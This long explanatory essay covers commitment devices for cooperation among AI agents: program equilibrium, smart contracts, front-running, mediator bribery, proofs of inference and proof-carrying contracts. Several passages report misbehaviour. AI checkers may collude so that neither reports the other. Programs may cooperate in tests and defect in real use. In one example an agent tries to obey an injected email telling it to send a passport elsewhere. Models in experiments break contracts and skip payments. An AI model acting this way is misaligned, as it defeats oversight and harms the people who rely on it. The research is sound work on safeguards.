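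The researchers also varied the agents' instructions. They told some simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. The researchers used the results to simulate a population in which successful types of agent become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In the Coin Game, the agents told simply to maximise their payoff always took over.

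Glass wrote the strategies in ordinary English instead of code. In each encounter, one player has 60, sees the other player's strategy, and either splits the money equally or keeps it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both strategies and decided what the strategy of the player with the 60 required. Glass paired each of nine strategies with every strategy, including itself, in both roles, which made 81 decisions.

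The strategy that came first shares with another player if and only if that player would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always taking came last. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend much on which model reads the strategies. It may depend more on which strategies Glass included and on the payoffs, which favour cooperation. Glass assumed that each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving half as it loses by giving half away. In the book swap, a player gains only twice as much from receiving a book as it loses by sending one.

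When the winning strategy met its own copy, each side's rule was to share if the other would. Sharing and taking both fit this pair of promises, which is circular like the earlier one. The model chose sharing, although nothing in the text required it to. Glass attributes this choice to the model and not to the strategy, so another reader could settle the same promises differently. Strategies written in English avoid the problem of the comma, since a model can recognise the same rule in other words, but the players have to trust the model to read their strategies correctly.

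### The program shown and the program run

Ann can rely on Ben's promise only as far as she has evidence that he will run the program he showed her. Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall* that program equilibrium can fail when players can't fully inspect the code, or when someone can change it after the inspection. Ben could show Ann a program identical to hers and then run one that keeps his book, which would give him 3 and her 0. Eve did something similar when she announced her lawyer's terms and then secretly changed them.

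Duclaux and colleagues proved a general version of this point. They assumed each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the player wants. If players also don't choose programs at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, so in the book swap nobody sends anything.

If Ann tests Ben's program on sample cases instead of reading it, he can write one that cooperates in the tests and defects in the real swap, provided the program can tell the two apart. She would do better with proof that the program he showed her is the one running, which some hardware and blockchains can provide.

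Players may also know something about each other's programs without knowing everything. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations made up of eight fixed programs, in which programs that earned more became more common. When the programs could identify each other exactly, every population ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. In a variant with ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. This offers one answer to which equilibrium players will reach, a question the folk theorem leaves open. But the result depends on the choice of programs and on many rounds of selection, which two people making a single agreement don't have.

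The researchers then gave the programs only partial information about which opponent they faced. As the information got worse, cooperation ended abruptly. In one set of simulations, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing an opponent with which they would cooperate. When the information removed 48% of their uncertainty about the opponent, full cooperation was an equilibrium, and every population reached it. At 47%, every equilibrium was mutual defection. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify their opponents exactly.

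Duclaux and colleagues chose the prisoner's dilemma because it can also represent collusion. Developers sometimes use one AI system to check or challenge another, and want each to report the other's misconduct. If both systems would gain by staying silent, cooperation between them means that neither reports the other, and the check fails. The people relying on the check may want the systems to have less information about each other, whereas Ann and Ben want their programs to be as easy to read as possible.

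## Smart contracts, mediators and their weaknesses

In the book swap, each player has to be sure that the other will run the program they submitted. A blockchain can provide that assurance. It is a record that many computers keep jointly under agreed rules, so no single party can secretly rewrite it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and transfers them when coded conditions are met.

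### A deposit that code holds

Ben could use a smart contract to back his promise to repay Ann 15:

1. They agree on the code and put it on the blockchain, where both can read it.
2. Ben sends the contract a bond worth 20. From then on, only the code can move it.
3. Ann checks that the bond is there and lends him 10.
4. If Ben pays 15 into the contract by the due date, the code sends the money to Ann and the bond back to Ben. If he doesn't, the code lets Ann collect the bond.

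Once the bond is in place, Ben can't refuse to forfeit it if he fails to repay, and Ann can't keep it after he has repaid, as she could if he had handed it to her directly. The contract also detects every breach, because the repayment has to pass through it, so a bond worth 15 is enough. But Ben must already own something of that value that a blockchain can hold. He also loses the bond if his payment arrives an hour late, unless the code allows for late payment.

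Making the contract impossible to cancel would not solve Eve's problem. She promised to pay Gus 2 if she accepted Dan's offer of 1, and Dan ignored the promise because she and Gus could cancel it. Suppose a smart contract holds her 2 and has no cancellation clause. She and Gus can still sign a second contract, under which he hands back 1.50 of the 2 he receives. They then gain 0.50 each if she accepts Dan's offer and nothing if she refuses, so Dan still offers 1. Code that destroys the 2 instead of paying it to Gus would work better, because it leaves Eve with nobody to bargain with.

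Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that AI agents can use smart contracts just as people do. One agent can write a contract that pays another if certain conditions are met, and the other can read the code before relying on it. Legal contracts and public announcements depend on threats or social norms, and it is unclear how reliably language models respond to either. Chan and colleagues therefore expect software commitment devices to be more useful in the short term.

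They also suggest assurance contracts, which work like the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Suppose ten agents would each gain 3 from a project that costs 20. Each deposits 2, and the code pays for the project only if all ten deposits arrive. Otherwise it returns the money. An agent that deposits gains 1 if the others do too and loses nothing if they don't. It can't gain by leaving the others to pay, because the project needs every deposit.

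### Commitments that researchers take for granted

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argue in their position paper, *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, that research on cooperation between AI systems assumes commitments that real devices provide only imperfectly. They support this with examples and other researchers' studies rather than an experiment of their own. Several of them worked at Flashbots and the Ethereum Foundation, which develop blockchain technology, so they knew the devices well but also had an interest in encouraging research on them.

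Program equilibrium assumes that each player runs the program it showed the others. Some learning methods assume that an agent can see its opponents' parameters, the numbers that determine how they behave. Other methods rely on a mediator, a third party that receives the players' choices, or the authority to choose for them, and acts by a stated rule. In each case, somebody has to make sure that the program, parameters or rule shown to the players is the one actually in use.

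Sun and colleagues use blockchains as evidence of what happens when people have money at stake. Traders there already delegate decisions to code, and the incentives to exploit that code range from several million dollars to billions. Blockchains also have mediators, called block producers. Transactions enter the record in batches called blocks, and the producer of the next block decides which transactions go in and in what order. The producer can read the waiting transactions, simulate the results of different orders, and add transactions of its own.

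The profit available to someone with this power is called maximal extractable value (MEV). Oesterheld's programs cooperate because each can simulate the other. Sun and colleagues point out that if only the mediator can simulate the others, it can use that ability to take their money.

### Trading ahead of an order

In an invented example, Fay wants to exchange 100 units of a digital token called A for another called B. She uses a smart contract that holds a pool of 1,000 A and 1,000 B and trades with anyone. The code sets the price by keeping the product of the two amounts at 1,000,000, and it charges no fees. After Fay pays in 100 A, the pool has 1,100 A, so it must keep 1,000,000 ÷ 1,100 = 909.1 B. She gets the remaining 90.9 B.

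Now suppose Hal sees her order waiting and gets his own swap into the block just ahead of it. As soon as her order executes, he sells what he bought.

| Step | A in the pool | B in the pool | What the trader gets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Hal pays in 100 A | 1,100 | 909.1 | 90.9 B |
| Fay pays in 100 A | 1,200 | 833.3 | 75.8 B |
| Hal pays in 90.9 B | 1,082 | 924.2 | 118.0 A |

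Fay gets about 15 B less than she would have without Hal, who makes a profit of 18 A. The code worked as written, and nobody broke a promise. Hal may be the block producer, or he may have paid the block producer for the places on either side of Fay's order. If he had had more money and swapped 1,000 A first, Fay would have got only 23.8 B and he would have gained 75.6 A.

Fay can limit the damage by adding a condition that her order fails unless she gets at least 90 B. If Hal then swaps 100 A ahead of her, her order fails and he makes nothing. He can swap at most about 5.3 A without making it fail, for a profit of only 1.1 A. If her minimum were 85 B, he could swap 35.8 A and gain 7.1 A.

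However, a strict minimum can make Fay's order fail even when nobody is trying to exploit her. If another customer happens to swap 10 A just before her, she would get 89.2 B, so her order would fail. Like Omar with his savings rule, she has to choose between protection and flexibility.

She could also try to hide her order until its place in the block is fixed. Sun and colleagues recommend considering privacy technology of this kind, but note that it can slow a system down, require special hardware and restrict what contracts can express.

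### Mediators who can cheat unseen

Fay can at least see what Hal did by looking at the finished block, but other mediators can cheat without leaving evidence. In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best to offer what the item is worth to them. If the bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60, but an auctioneer who has read both bids can invent a third bid of 95 and charge 95. The winner has no way to tell that the third bid is fake. Sun and colleagues count this as another example of MEV.

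In *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (2020), the economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li called an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain by cheating in ways that no bidder would detect. A sealed second-price auction fails this test because the auctioneer can invent a bid to raise the price the winner pays. A sealed auction in which the winner pays her own bid passes, since an invented bid can't raise the price. However, it gives bidders a reason to offer less than the item is worth to them. Akbarpour and Li proved that, under standard assumptions, an auction that earns the seller as much as possible can't be credible, finish in one round and make honest bidding the best strategy all at once.

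Cryptography offers a way round this result. Each bidder first publishes a scrambled version of her bid, which nobody else can read and she can't change. She reveals the bid only when all the scrambled bids are in, so the auctioneer can no longer invent a bid after seeing the others. He could still publish several false bids in advance and reveal only the most profitable one, so the rules need to require a deposit that anyone who fails to reveal a bid forfeits.

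An auctioneer could also commit to forgetting what he has read. Schlegel and Sun suggest programming software agents to delete secrets after use and running them on trusted hardware, a protected part of a chip that can prove which program it is running. An auctioneer who had provably forgotten the losing bids couldn't exploit them later. The same method would help someone selling information. A buyer's agent could inspect the information before buying, and the program would delete the agent's copy if the buyer refused the price.

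Sun and colleagues expect AI systems to face the same problem. Companies may not want to reveal their agents' parameters, so they might ask a mediator to vouch for them. An agent could then bribe the mediator to report false parameters, and the mediator would risk little because no single agent could prove that the mediator had cheated. Agents could instead learn what their opponents are like by watching them, but they would lose some of the gains from cooperation. Methods that use a shared training process to make agents cooperative have a similar weakness, because the agents need somebody to certify how their opponents learned.

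Sun and colleagues cite antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions as a reminder that trusting one powerful mediator is risky, even if it has a long-term reputation to protect. Checking identities is also harder with software agents, because one person can create many of them.

An example with two cars at a crossing shows how bribery can corrupt a mediator. The mediator picks one car at random to stop, which earns that car 2. The other car goes fast two-thirds of the time, earning 7, and otherwise goes cautiously, earning 6. Each car therefore earns 4.33 on average. If one car bribes the mediator to send it through fast every time, it earns 7 before paying the bribe, so it would pay up to 2.67 per crossing. The other car then always stops, and its earnings fall to 2.

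One such draw does not prove that the mediator is dishonest, because an honest one would produce it a third of the time. Ten in a row would happen by chance only about once in 59,000 tries. A mediator who always favoured the same car would therefore soon look suspicious, but one who took only occasional bribes would be much harder to catch.

The arrangement has other weaknesses even if the mediator is honest. A car signalled to go cautiously knows that the other will stop, so it would gain 1 by going fast. Sun and colleagues suggest that the car could commit to destroying more than 1 if it disobeys. The cars could also inspect each other's programs, as in the book swap. But an owner might then alter his car's sensors so that it mistakes the cautious signal for the fast one. The car would still run the program that the other car inspected, but it would be acting on false information.

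Sun and colleagues therefore call for tests of how well AI agents coordinate in many kinds of games when they must use real commitment devices. They propose running existing cooperative-AI methods on blockchains, where attackers have real money to gain. Their evidence from MEV shows that people exploit mediators' powers when it is profitable, but it doesn't measure how often AI agents would offer bribes or fall victim to them.

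### Proof in advance or penalties afterwards

There are two main ways to keep a mediator or an agent honest. One is to demand proof that it has followed the rules before relying on what it did. The other is to let it act, monitor the results and punish cheating. Sun and colleagues found in 2023 that most working systems relied on monitoring, because proofs were complicated and expensive.

Like Ben's bond, monitoring fails when a rare opportunity is worth far more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues cite an April 2023 incident in which someone exploited a mismatch between possible gains and losses, causing a $20 million loss.

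A proof works no matter how much someone could gain by cheating. The company running a model first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which no other model will match. With each output, the company then supplies a mathematical proof that the fingerprinted model produced that output from the given input. Others can check the proof without having the model, so Ben could no longer show Ann one program and run another.

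According to Sun and colleagues (2023), such proofs take 10 to 20 times the computing resources of the computation itself, for small models such as GPT-2 on an ordinary processor. But Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that producing a proof usually takes several orders of magnitude longer than the computation. One system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had correctly processed 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) in one pass. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply this way, one token at a time, would take about 18 days.

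Costs have since fallen a lot. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a whole sequence of 4,096 tokens at once for a model with 32 billion parameters. This took 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor, which costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. The proof took 50 times as long as running the model with Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as with faster standard software. The overhead is therefore no lower than Sun and colleagues' figure, but the model is far larger.

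Solberg's system proves only the work of a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers. The two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. Each proof is 135 megabytes. It also reveals a little about the model, so a company that wants to keep its model secret couldn't safely publish many proofs. Solberg describes another new system, Anthropic's FlashProve, which keeps the model secret and handles about 111 tokens a second for a much larger model, but by default each of its proofs checks only one token of output.

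Proving how someone trained a model is harder. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Another system, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), avoids this delay by certifying how well the finished model performs. That would help a customer judge the model's quality, but an agent still wouldn't know whether its opponent's training had made it cooperative.

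Methods that need less computation give weaker assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check random parts of a computation. The company running the model commits to a record of the whole computation, then reveals the parts that the checker picks. For a model with 7 billion parameters, committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM. Random checks can miss cheating, so there also has to be a penalty for it.

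Trusted hardware adds little to a program's running time. Schlegel and Sun cite a slowdown of at most 7% on one type of Nvidia chip. But researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring its timing and memory use. Users must also trust the manufacturer.

| Method | Extra cost | What the other side has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full proof | About 50 times the computation in Solberg's test | The cryptography and the checking software |
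| Random checks | Milliseconds | That the penalty is large enough for the chance of detection |
| Trusted hardware | Up to 7% more time | The chip's maker, and that nobody has broken the chip's defences |
| Several providers repeat the work | At least double the computation | That at least one of them is honest |

A full proof would cost 6.4 cents, which is little for an agent signing a contract worth thousands of dollars but a lot for a chatbot answering routine questions. Companies might therefore use proofs only for the few decisions where cheating would be most profitable, which are also the ones where monitoring is weakest.

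### Facts from outside the blockchain

Even a perfect proof can't show that a computation started from true information. A smart contract can check whether Ben has paid 15 into it, but not whether a flood has destroyed his business. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agreement whose terms depend on a building's appearance or condition. They say smart contracts can't be used without a reliable digital source for such facts.

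If Ann and Ben want a flood clause, they could name a weather service and have the code read its reports. Like any referee, the service can make mistakes or take bribes, and the code will pay out even if the report is false.

This can get worse when many contracts share a source. Nobody would pay more than 20 for a false report if only one contract with a bond of 20 depends on the weather service, but if a thousand such contracts do, one false report could be worth up to 20,000. A deposit from the service would have to cover that total.

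Code also can't correct a commitment that an agent should never have made. As Chan and colleagues point out, an agent that misunderstands its user might commit her money to a project she doesn't support. Unlike Ann and Ben, she would want the contract to be easy to undo. More effective cooperation between agents may also harm people outside the agreement, including those less able to use the technology.

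### A travel contract with a proof at every step

Most of what people ask agents to do, such as sending emails and booking hotels, happens outside a blockchain. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose a way to enforce agreements about such tasks. Their main example is a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which works for a company with its own interests.

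The contract has three rules that must hold throughout:

- the agent may commit no more than €2,000, including fees;
- it may send the passport only to the designated consulate;
- it may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The two sides choose the language model and prompt for the rating in advance. The agency earns €300 once it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

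A program called the Airlock holds the passport and the €300. It also isolates the agency's agent, which can act on the outside world only through the Airlock's tools. For each use of a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the rules will still hold, whatever happens as a result. The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and carries out the action only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof may be hard, but the agent does that work, and nobody has to trust the agent because the Airlock can easily check the proof.

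In a sample session, the agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed, and the Airlock rejects it. The agent asks for a rating and gets 5. When it asks again, the Airlock returns the recorded answer. The agent then finds the Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8, and books the first night for €900. That leaves €1,100, which it can divide as it likes between the other two nights.

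Later the agent reads an email telling it to send the passport to an unknown address. The agent tries to comply, but the Airlock rejects the request because the address isn't the consulate's. It doesn't need to detect that the email is a trick. The agent also tries and fails to collect its €300 before the visa arrives. Once the agent can prove that it has met the conditions, the Airlock pays the agency without the family's approval, so the family can't withhold the money after the work is done.

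Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the rules hold at every moment while the contract is in force, even if the agent is malicious. Nobody has to trust the agent, but the family and the agency do have to trust several other things:

- the program that checks proofs accepts only valid ones, and the Airlock runs as designed;
- the agent has no other way to reach the outside world;
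- the descriptions of the tools cover everything that can happen, such as a hotel adding a fee;
- the Airlock's records match reality, so that a booking it lists as confirmed is one that the hotel really confirmed;
- the rules, as written, protect what the family wants to protect.

For example, if a payment company charges more than its description allows, the family may go over budget even if every proof is valid. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend deciding before signing who will be responsible for each assumption and what will happen if it fails. The arrangement then relies on ordinary promises again, because the payment company's promise to respect its limits needs the backing of a deposit, an insurer or a court.

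The last assumption is the hardest to check, because a proof can show only that an action obeys the rules as written. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The agent could satisfy every clause and deliver a useless trip. The formal goal in their own example has a similar gap, since it requires a booking on each of the three nights but doesn't require the hotels to be in the same city.

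The agency can also serve its own interests without breaking the rules. If two hotels cost the same, the agent can book one rated 7 that pays a commission instead of one rated 9. A hotel might also write its description to get a higher rating from the model. Stricter enforcement wouldn't help with either problem, because the agent would be following the contract.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reusing contracts that experts have already reviewed. They also propose AI assistants that would draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that satisfy the contract but nobody wants. An assistant might show the family a trip with three hotels in three cities and ask whether that is acceptable. Software has checked the mathematical proofs, but Ciliberto and colleagues have yet to measure whether people can write contracts that capture what they want, or whether agents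 can find proofs quickly and cheaply enough to be useful.

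## Contracts among artificial agents, and what an agent can lose

The travel agency in Ciliberto and colleagues' example wants its €300, so it has a reason to make its agent do the job properly. The agent has no use for the money. Ben would repay Ann because, if he cheated, he might forfeit a bond, be refused later loans, be taken to court or feel guilty. Whether any of these could make an artificial agent keep a promise depends on what the agent can lose, and whether the prospect of losing it would change what the agent does.

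### What an agent can stake

An agent can post a bond in a smart contract, but the threat of forfeiting it deters only a promisor that takes the loss into account when choosing. Suppose Ben sends an agent to borrow from Ann, gives it 20 to post as a bond, and tells it to end the month with as much money as possible in his current account. The agent keeps the 30 and forfeits the bond, because its instructions don't count the 20. Ben would have to tell or train it to treat a forfeit like any other cost, and show it what is at stake when it decides. He has a good reason to do this because the money is his, and in that sense the bond influences the agent only through its effect on him.

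Reputation requires an identity that lasts. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that people can deploy agents remotely and easily create or destroy them, so others have little reason to trust them by default. An owner can replace an agent that has a bad record with a new one under another name. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers, which would allow reputation systems like those in online marketplaces.

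An agent's identifier would have to lead to someone with future business to lose. An agent that runs for one afternoon has none, but the company that runs it may have years of business ahead. If all the company's agents share one record, a breach by any of them counts against the rest. But the company can replace the underlying model overnight, and the old model's record is then poor evidence about the new one.

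Someone must also monitor what agents do, and who can do this depends on where the agents meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. Inside a single organisation, that organisation governs every agent. On a platform shared by several organisations, they agree on rules but none of them controls the whole. On the open internet, there is no central authority. The report lists standards for agents' identities among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

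A language model acts on the text it is given, so a promise it made yesterday has no effect today unless software stores the promise and supplies it again. Tang and colleagues gave some of their agents this ability, among others. A register of promises outside the model could remind the agent of what it promised and give the promisee evidence, if the agent can't delete entries. Keeping a record of promises could conflict with programming agents to delete secrets after use, because an agent that erases a whole negotiation also erases its promises. The software would have to store promises separately from secrets.

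Legal liability falls on the agent's owner, a person or company, since a court can't collect damages from a program that owns nothing. Like a bond, liability gives the owner a reason to choose a reliable agent and supervise it. Ann would need to know who the owner is, and the law would have to specify which of an agent's promises bind its owner. Hammond and colleagues list rules for assigning liability as one of the institutions that need more research. Even with good rules, a company with no assets could run an agent and have as little to lose from a judgment as Schelling's penniless contractor. As Schlegel and Sun note, legal contracts also leave things out and are costly to enforce, which matters more if agents make thousands of deals too small to be worth a lawsuit.

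Nobody knows whether a language model can feel guilt, but Ann needs only the behaviour that guilt produces. If training gave a model a firm disposition to keep its word, and others could recognise that disposition, Frank's argument would apply, and the model would get offers that less reliable models would not.

Current models don't seem to have such a disposition reliably. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested agents that negotiated contracts in ordinary language and then carried them out. The agents broke the contracts when it was convenient. Telling them not to, or having them deal with each other repeatedly, made breaches less common but often substantially reduced what they achieved. They also negotiated worse than a simple program that makes concessions by rule, and they left out contingencies that ordinary language would have let them cover. Models also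 differ in how they interpret promises. Shi and colleagues found that some treat an announcement as binding and others treat it as cheap talk.

Ann would also need evidence that Ben's agent has the disposition. A tester can run the same model thousands of times in different situations, which isn't possible with a person. But, as with the programs in the book swap, she would still need proof that Ben hadn't changed the agent or its instructions since the test.

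### When agents can bind themselves too well

Hammond and colleagues expect people to want agents that can make credible commitments, and they call this ability dual-use because it can do harm as well as good. One of their examples is ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. Suppose the files are worth 100 to the victim and she can't recover them any other way. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the criminals will restore them after she pays, she will pay up to 40. If software guarantees that they will, their promise becomes credible and she will pay up to 100, which makes the crime more profitable.

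A commitment can also hurt the party that makes it. Hammond and colleagues give the light-hearted example of Red Lobster, an American restaurant chain that offered customers endless shrimp. Some people have blamed the offer for the chain's bankruptcy.

The stakes are highest in war. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders could no longer order it. This made the threat more credible but left little chance of stopping a launch triggered by mistake. Hammond and colleagues compare Perimeter with an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. The missile defence system was not a commitment device, but the case suggests that the power to override a machine is a weak safeguard when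 people have little time and assume the machine is right.

Some threats are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives each side a reason to hand the decision to an agent. Both sides may also rush to commit first and end up bound to incompatible actions, like Ann and Carl with their opposing bonds. In a large network, a few agents' commitments might trigger many others.

Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions, limiting the kinds of commitment that agents can make, and designing agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. These safeguards also make commitments less credible, just as Dan ignored Eve's contract with Gus because Eve and Gus could renegotiate it. Hammond and colleagues also favour shared norms and reputation systems, which they think may help agents cooperate more than they help agents coerce each other. An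 agent could build a reputation for carrying out its threats, but it would have to accept the losses from carrying them out and avoid punishment afterwards.

### Paying the one who cooperates

Researchers studied contracts between simpler learning programs before language models could negotiate their own. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) is about multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. When their interests diverge, each may learn to pursue its own reward in ways that leave all of them worse off. Christoffersen and colleagues added a stage in which the programs could agree on contracts that move reward between them depending on their actions.

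If the programs can observe the whole state of the game and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium provably gives the best result for the group. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This result is stronger than the commitment folk theorem, which shows that good outcomes are possible but doesn't rule out bad ones. Roughly, if an outcome wasted some of the available gain, whoever proposes the contract could propose a better one and keep most of the difference.

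In the book swap, for example, Ann could propose that both send their books and Ben pays her 0.90. She would end with 2.90 and he with 1.10, which is more than the 1 he would get by refusing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that contracts of this kind can rule out wasteful outcomes but may divide the gains unequally. The proof also doesn't guarantee that programs will learn to reach the equilibrium. Christoffersen and colleagues ran into practical problems with learning and designed a training method, MOCA, that led to high total rewards.

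The book swap also shows how large a payment has to be to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that if only one of them sends a book, the other pays the sender an amount t. Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Ben sends | Ben keeps |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Ann sends | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| Ann keeps | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If Ben sends his book, Ann gets 2 by sending hers and 3 − t by keeping it. If Ben keeps his, she gets t by sending hers and 1 by keeping it. In both cases she does better to send her book when the payment t is more than 1, and the same is true for Ben. With a payment of 1.5, both send their books whatever they expect of each other, and neither pays. With a payment of 0.8, each still does better by keeping their book.

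This is the same condition as for the bond, since a player gains exactly 1 by defecting, but here the money goes to the player who cooperated. If Ben keeps his book when t is 1.5, Ann gets 1.5, whereas she would get nothing if he forfeited a bond to charity. Both players must accept the contract before it takes effect. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments each player can promise without the other's agreement do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

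### Four arrangements compared

Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts against three other ways of encouraging cooperation between language models. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. The six played four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the book swap;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each earns that price. If not, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2;
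- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns;
- a public goods game, in which three players can pay into a fund that grows by half and is then shared equally among them.

Each game creates the same kind of conflict as the book swap. In the traveller's dilemma, the sellers earn $5 each if both name $5. But a seller who expects the other to name $5 can earn $6 by naming $4, and if both keep reasoning this way, they end up naming $2.

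The researchers told every model to maximise its own points, replaced the names of the actions with neutral labels, and tried every combination of models. They compared the games on their own with these arrangements:

- Repetition: the same players meet again and see the last three rounds. The instructions gave an 80% chance of another round each time.
- Reputation: players change partners every round and see their new partner's recent record. A second version also includes the records of that partner's earlier partners.
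- Mediation: players can let a mediator choose for them by a published rule. For example, it might cooperate for everyone if all of them delegate, and defect for those who delegate if anyone does not.
- Contract: players agree on payments between them that depend on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or a contract, and the models voted on the proposals. The winning proposal applied, except that a contract took effect only if every model then accepted it. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff when all players defect and 100% is the payoff when all cooperate.

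| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% |

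Without any arrangement, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions, though less often in the public goods game. Contracts performed best on average, mainly because of their results in the public goods game. They did no better than mediation in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did better than both contracts and mediation in the trust game.

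Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support complete cooperation among rational players, so the gaps must come from how the models used these mechanisms. A good contract leaves the models little to work out, because once it is in force, cooperating can be the best choice whatever the others do, as it is for Ann when t is 1.5. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defecting in every case. Because the models voted on the proposals, one good contract was often enough for the whole group. With mediation, by contrast, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a good mediator had won the vote.

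The reputation results suggest that identifiers alone may not be enough to make agents behave well. A record gives an agent a reason to behave well only if others treat it better for having a good one. These models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. They did punish defectors, defecting against them at rates of 80% to 100%. Showing the models more of the past made matters worse, perhaps because they handle long histories badly.

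The researchers also simulated what would happen if people gradually switched to the models that earned more. With no arrangement, cooperation fell further, to 2% on the same scale. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to 99–100%, because models that defected or used the arrangement poorly became less common. This is encouraging, but the simulation only changed the mix of the same six models. Real competition would also attract agents designed to exploit the arrangement.

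A contract can also bind an agent to poor terms. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. The figure varied a lot between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues noticed that Claude was sometimes too generous when contracts were available.

The experiment left out most of the difficulties with real contracts. Payments were automatic, every player could see what the others had done, and points were worth the same to all of them. The models had nothing to lose except points that the researchers had told them to maximise.

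### Terms in code and terms that a judge reads

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how agents write down their agreements. Two players start in one corner of a board of red and blue squares and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a square, a player gives up a chip of the same colour. One player has almost only red chips and the other almost only blue. Each earns 20 points for finishing and 5 for each chip left.

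Each player could promise to pay for some of the other's moves if the other did the same, but nothing forced them to pay. Six models, each playing against a copy of itself, failed to make 32% of the promised payments on average. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game began. In one version, another language model turned their agreement into a list of squares, with the player who would pay for each. Both players had to approve the list, and the program then made the payments automatically. A player without the chips to pay scored zero. In another version, the extra model acted as a judge instead of writing a list. At each turn, it read the whole negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered the next move.

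On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, the results differed sharply:

| Contract | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---:|
| None | 61% |
| Terms in code | 79% |
| Terms that a judge reads | 46% |

Players did worse with a judge than with no contract at all. Wyse and colleagues report that the judge was highly accurate, and that contracts with a judge and contracts in code each covered about 2.6 squares per game. But the two players needed help with four squares between them, so they had to arrange the rest during the game. Players with coded contracts agreed on 1.4 further deals per game, compared with 0.7 for players with a judge. When players with a judge turned down a deal, they said in 94% of cases that the contract made it unnecessary, compared with 74% for players with coded contracts. Coded contracts may make it easier to notice what is missing because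 they list the squares.

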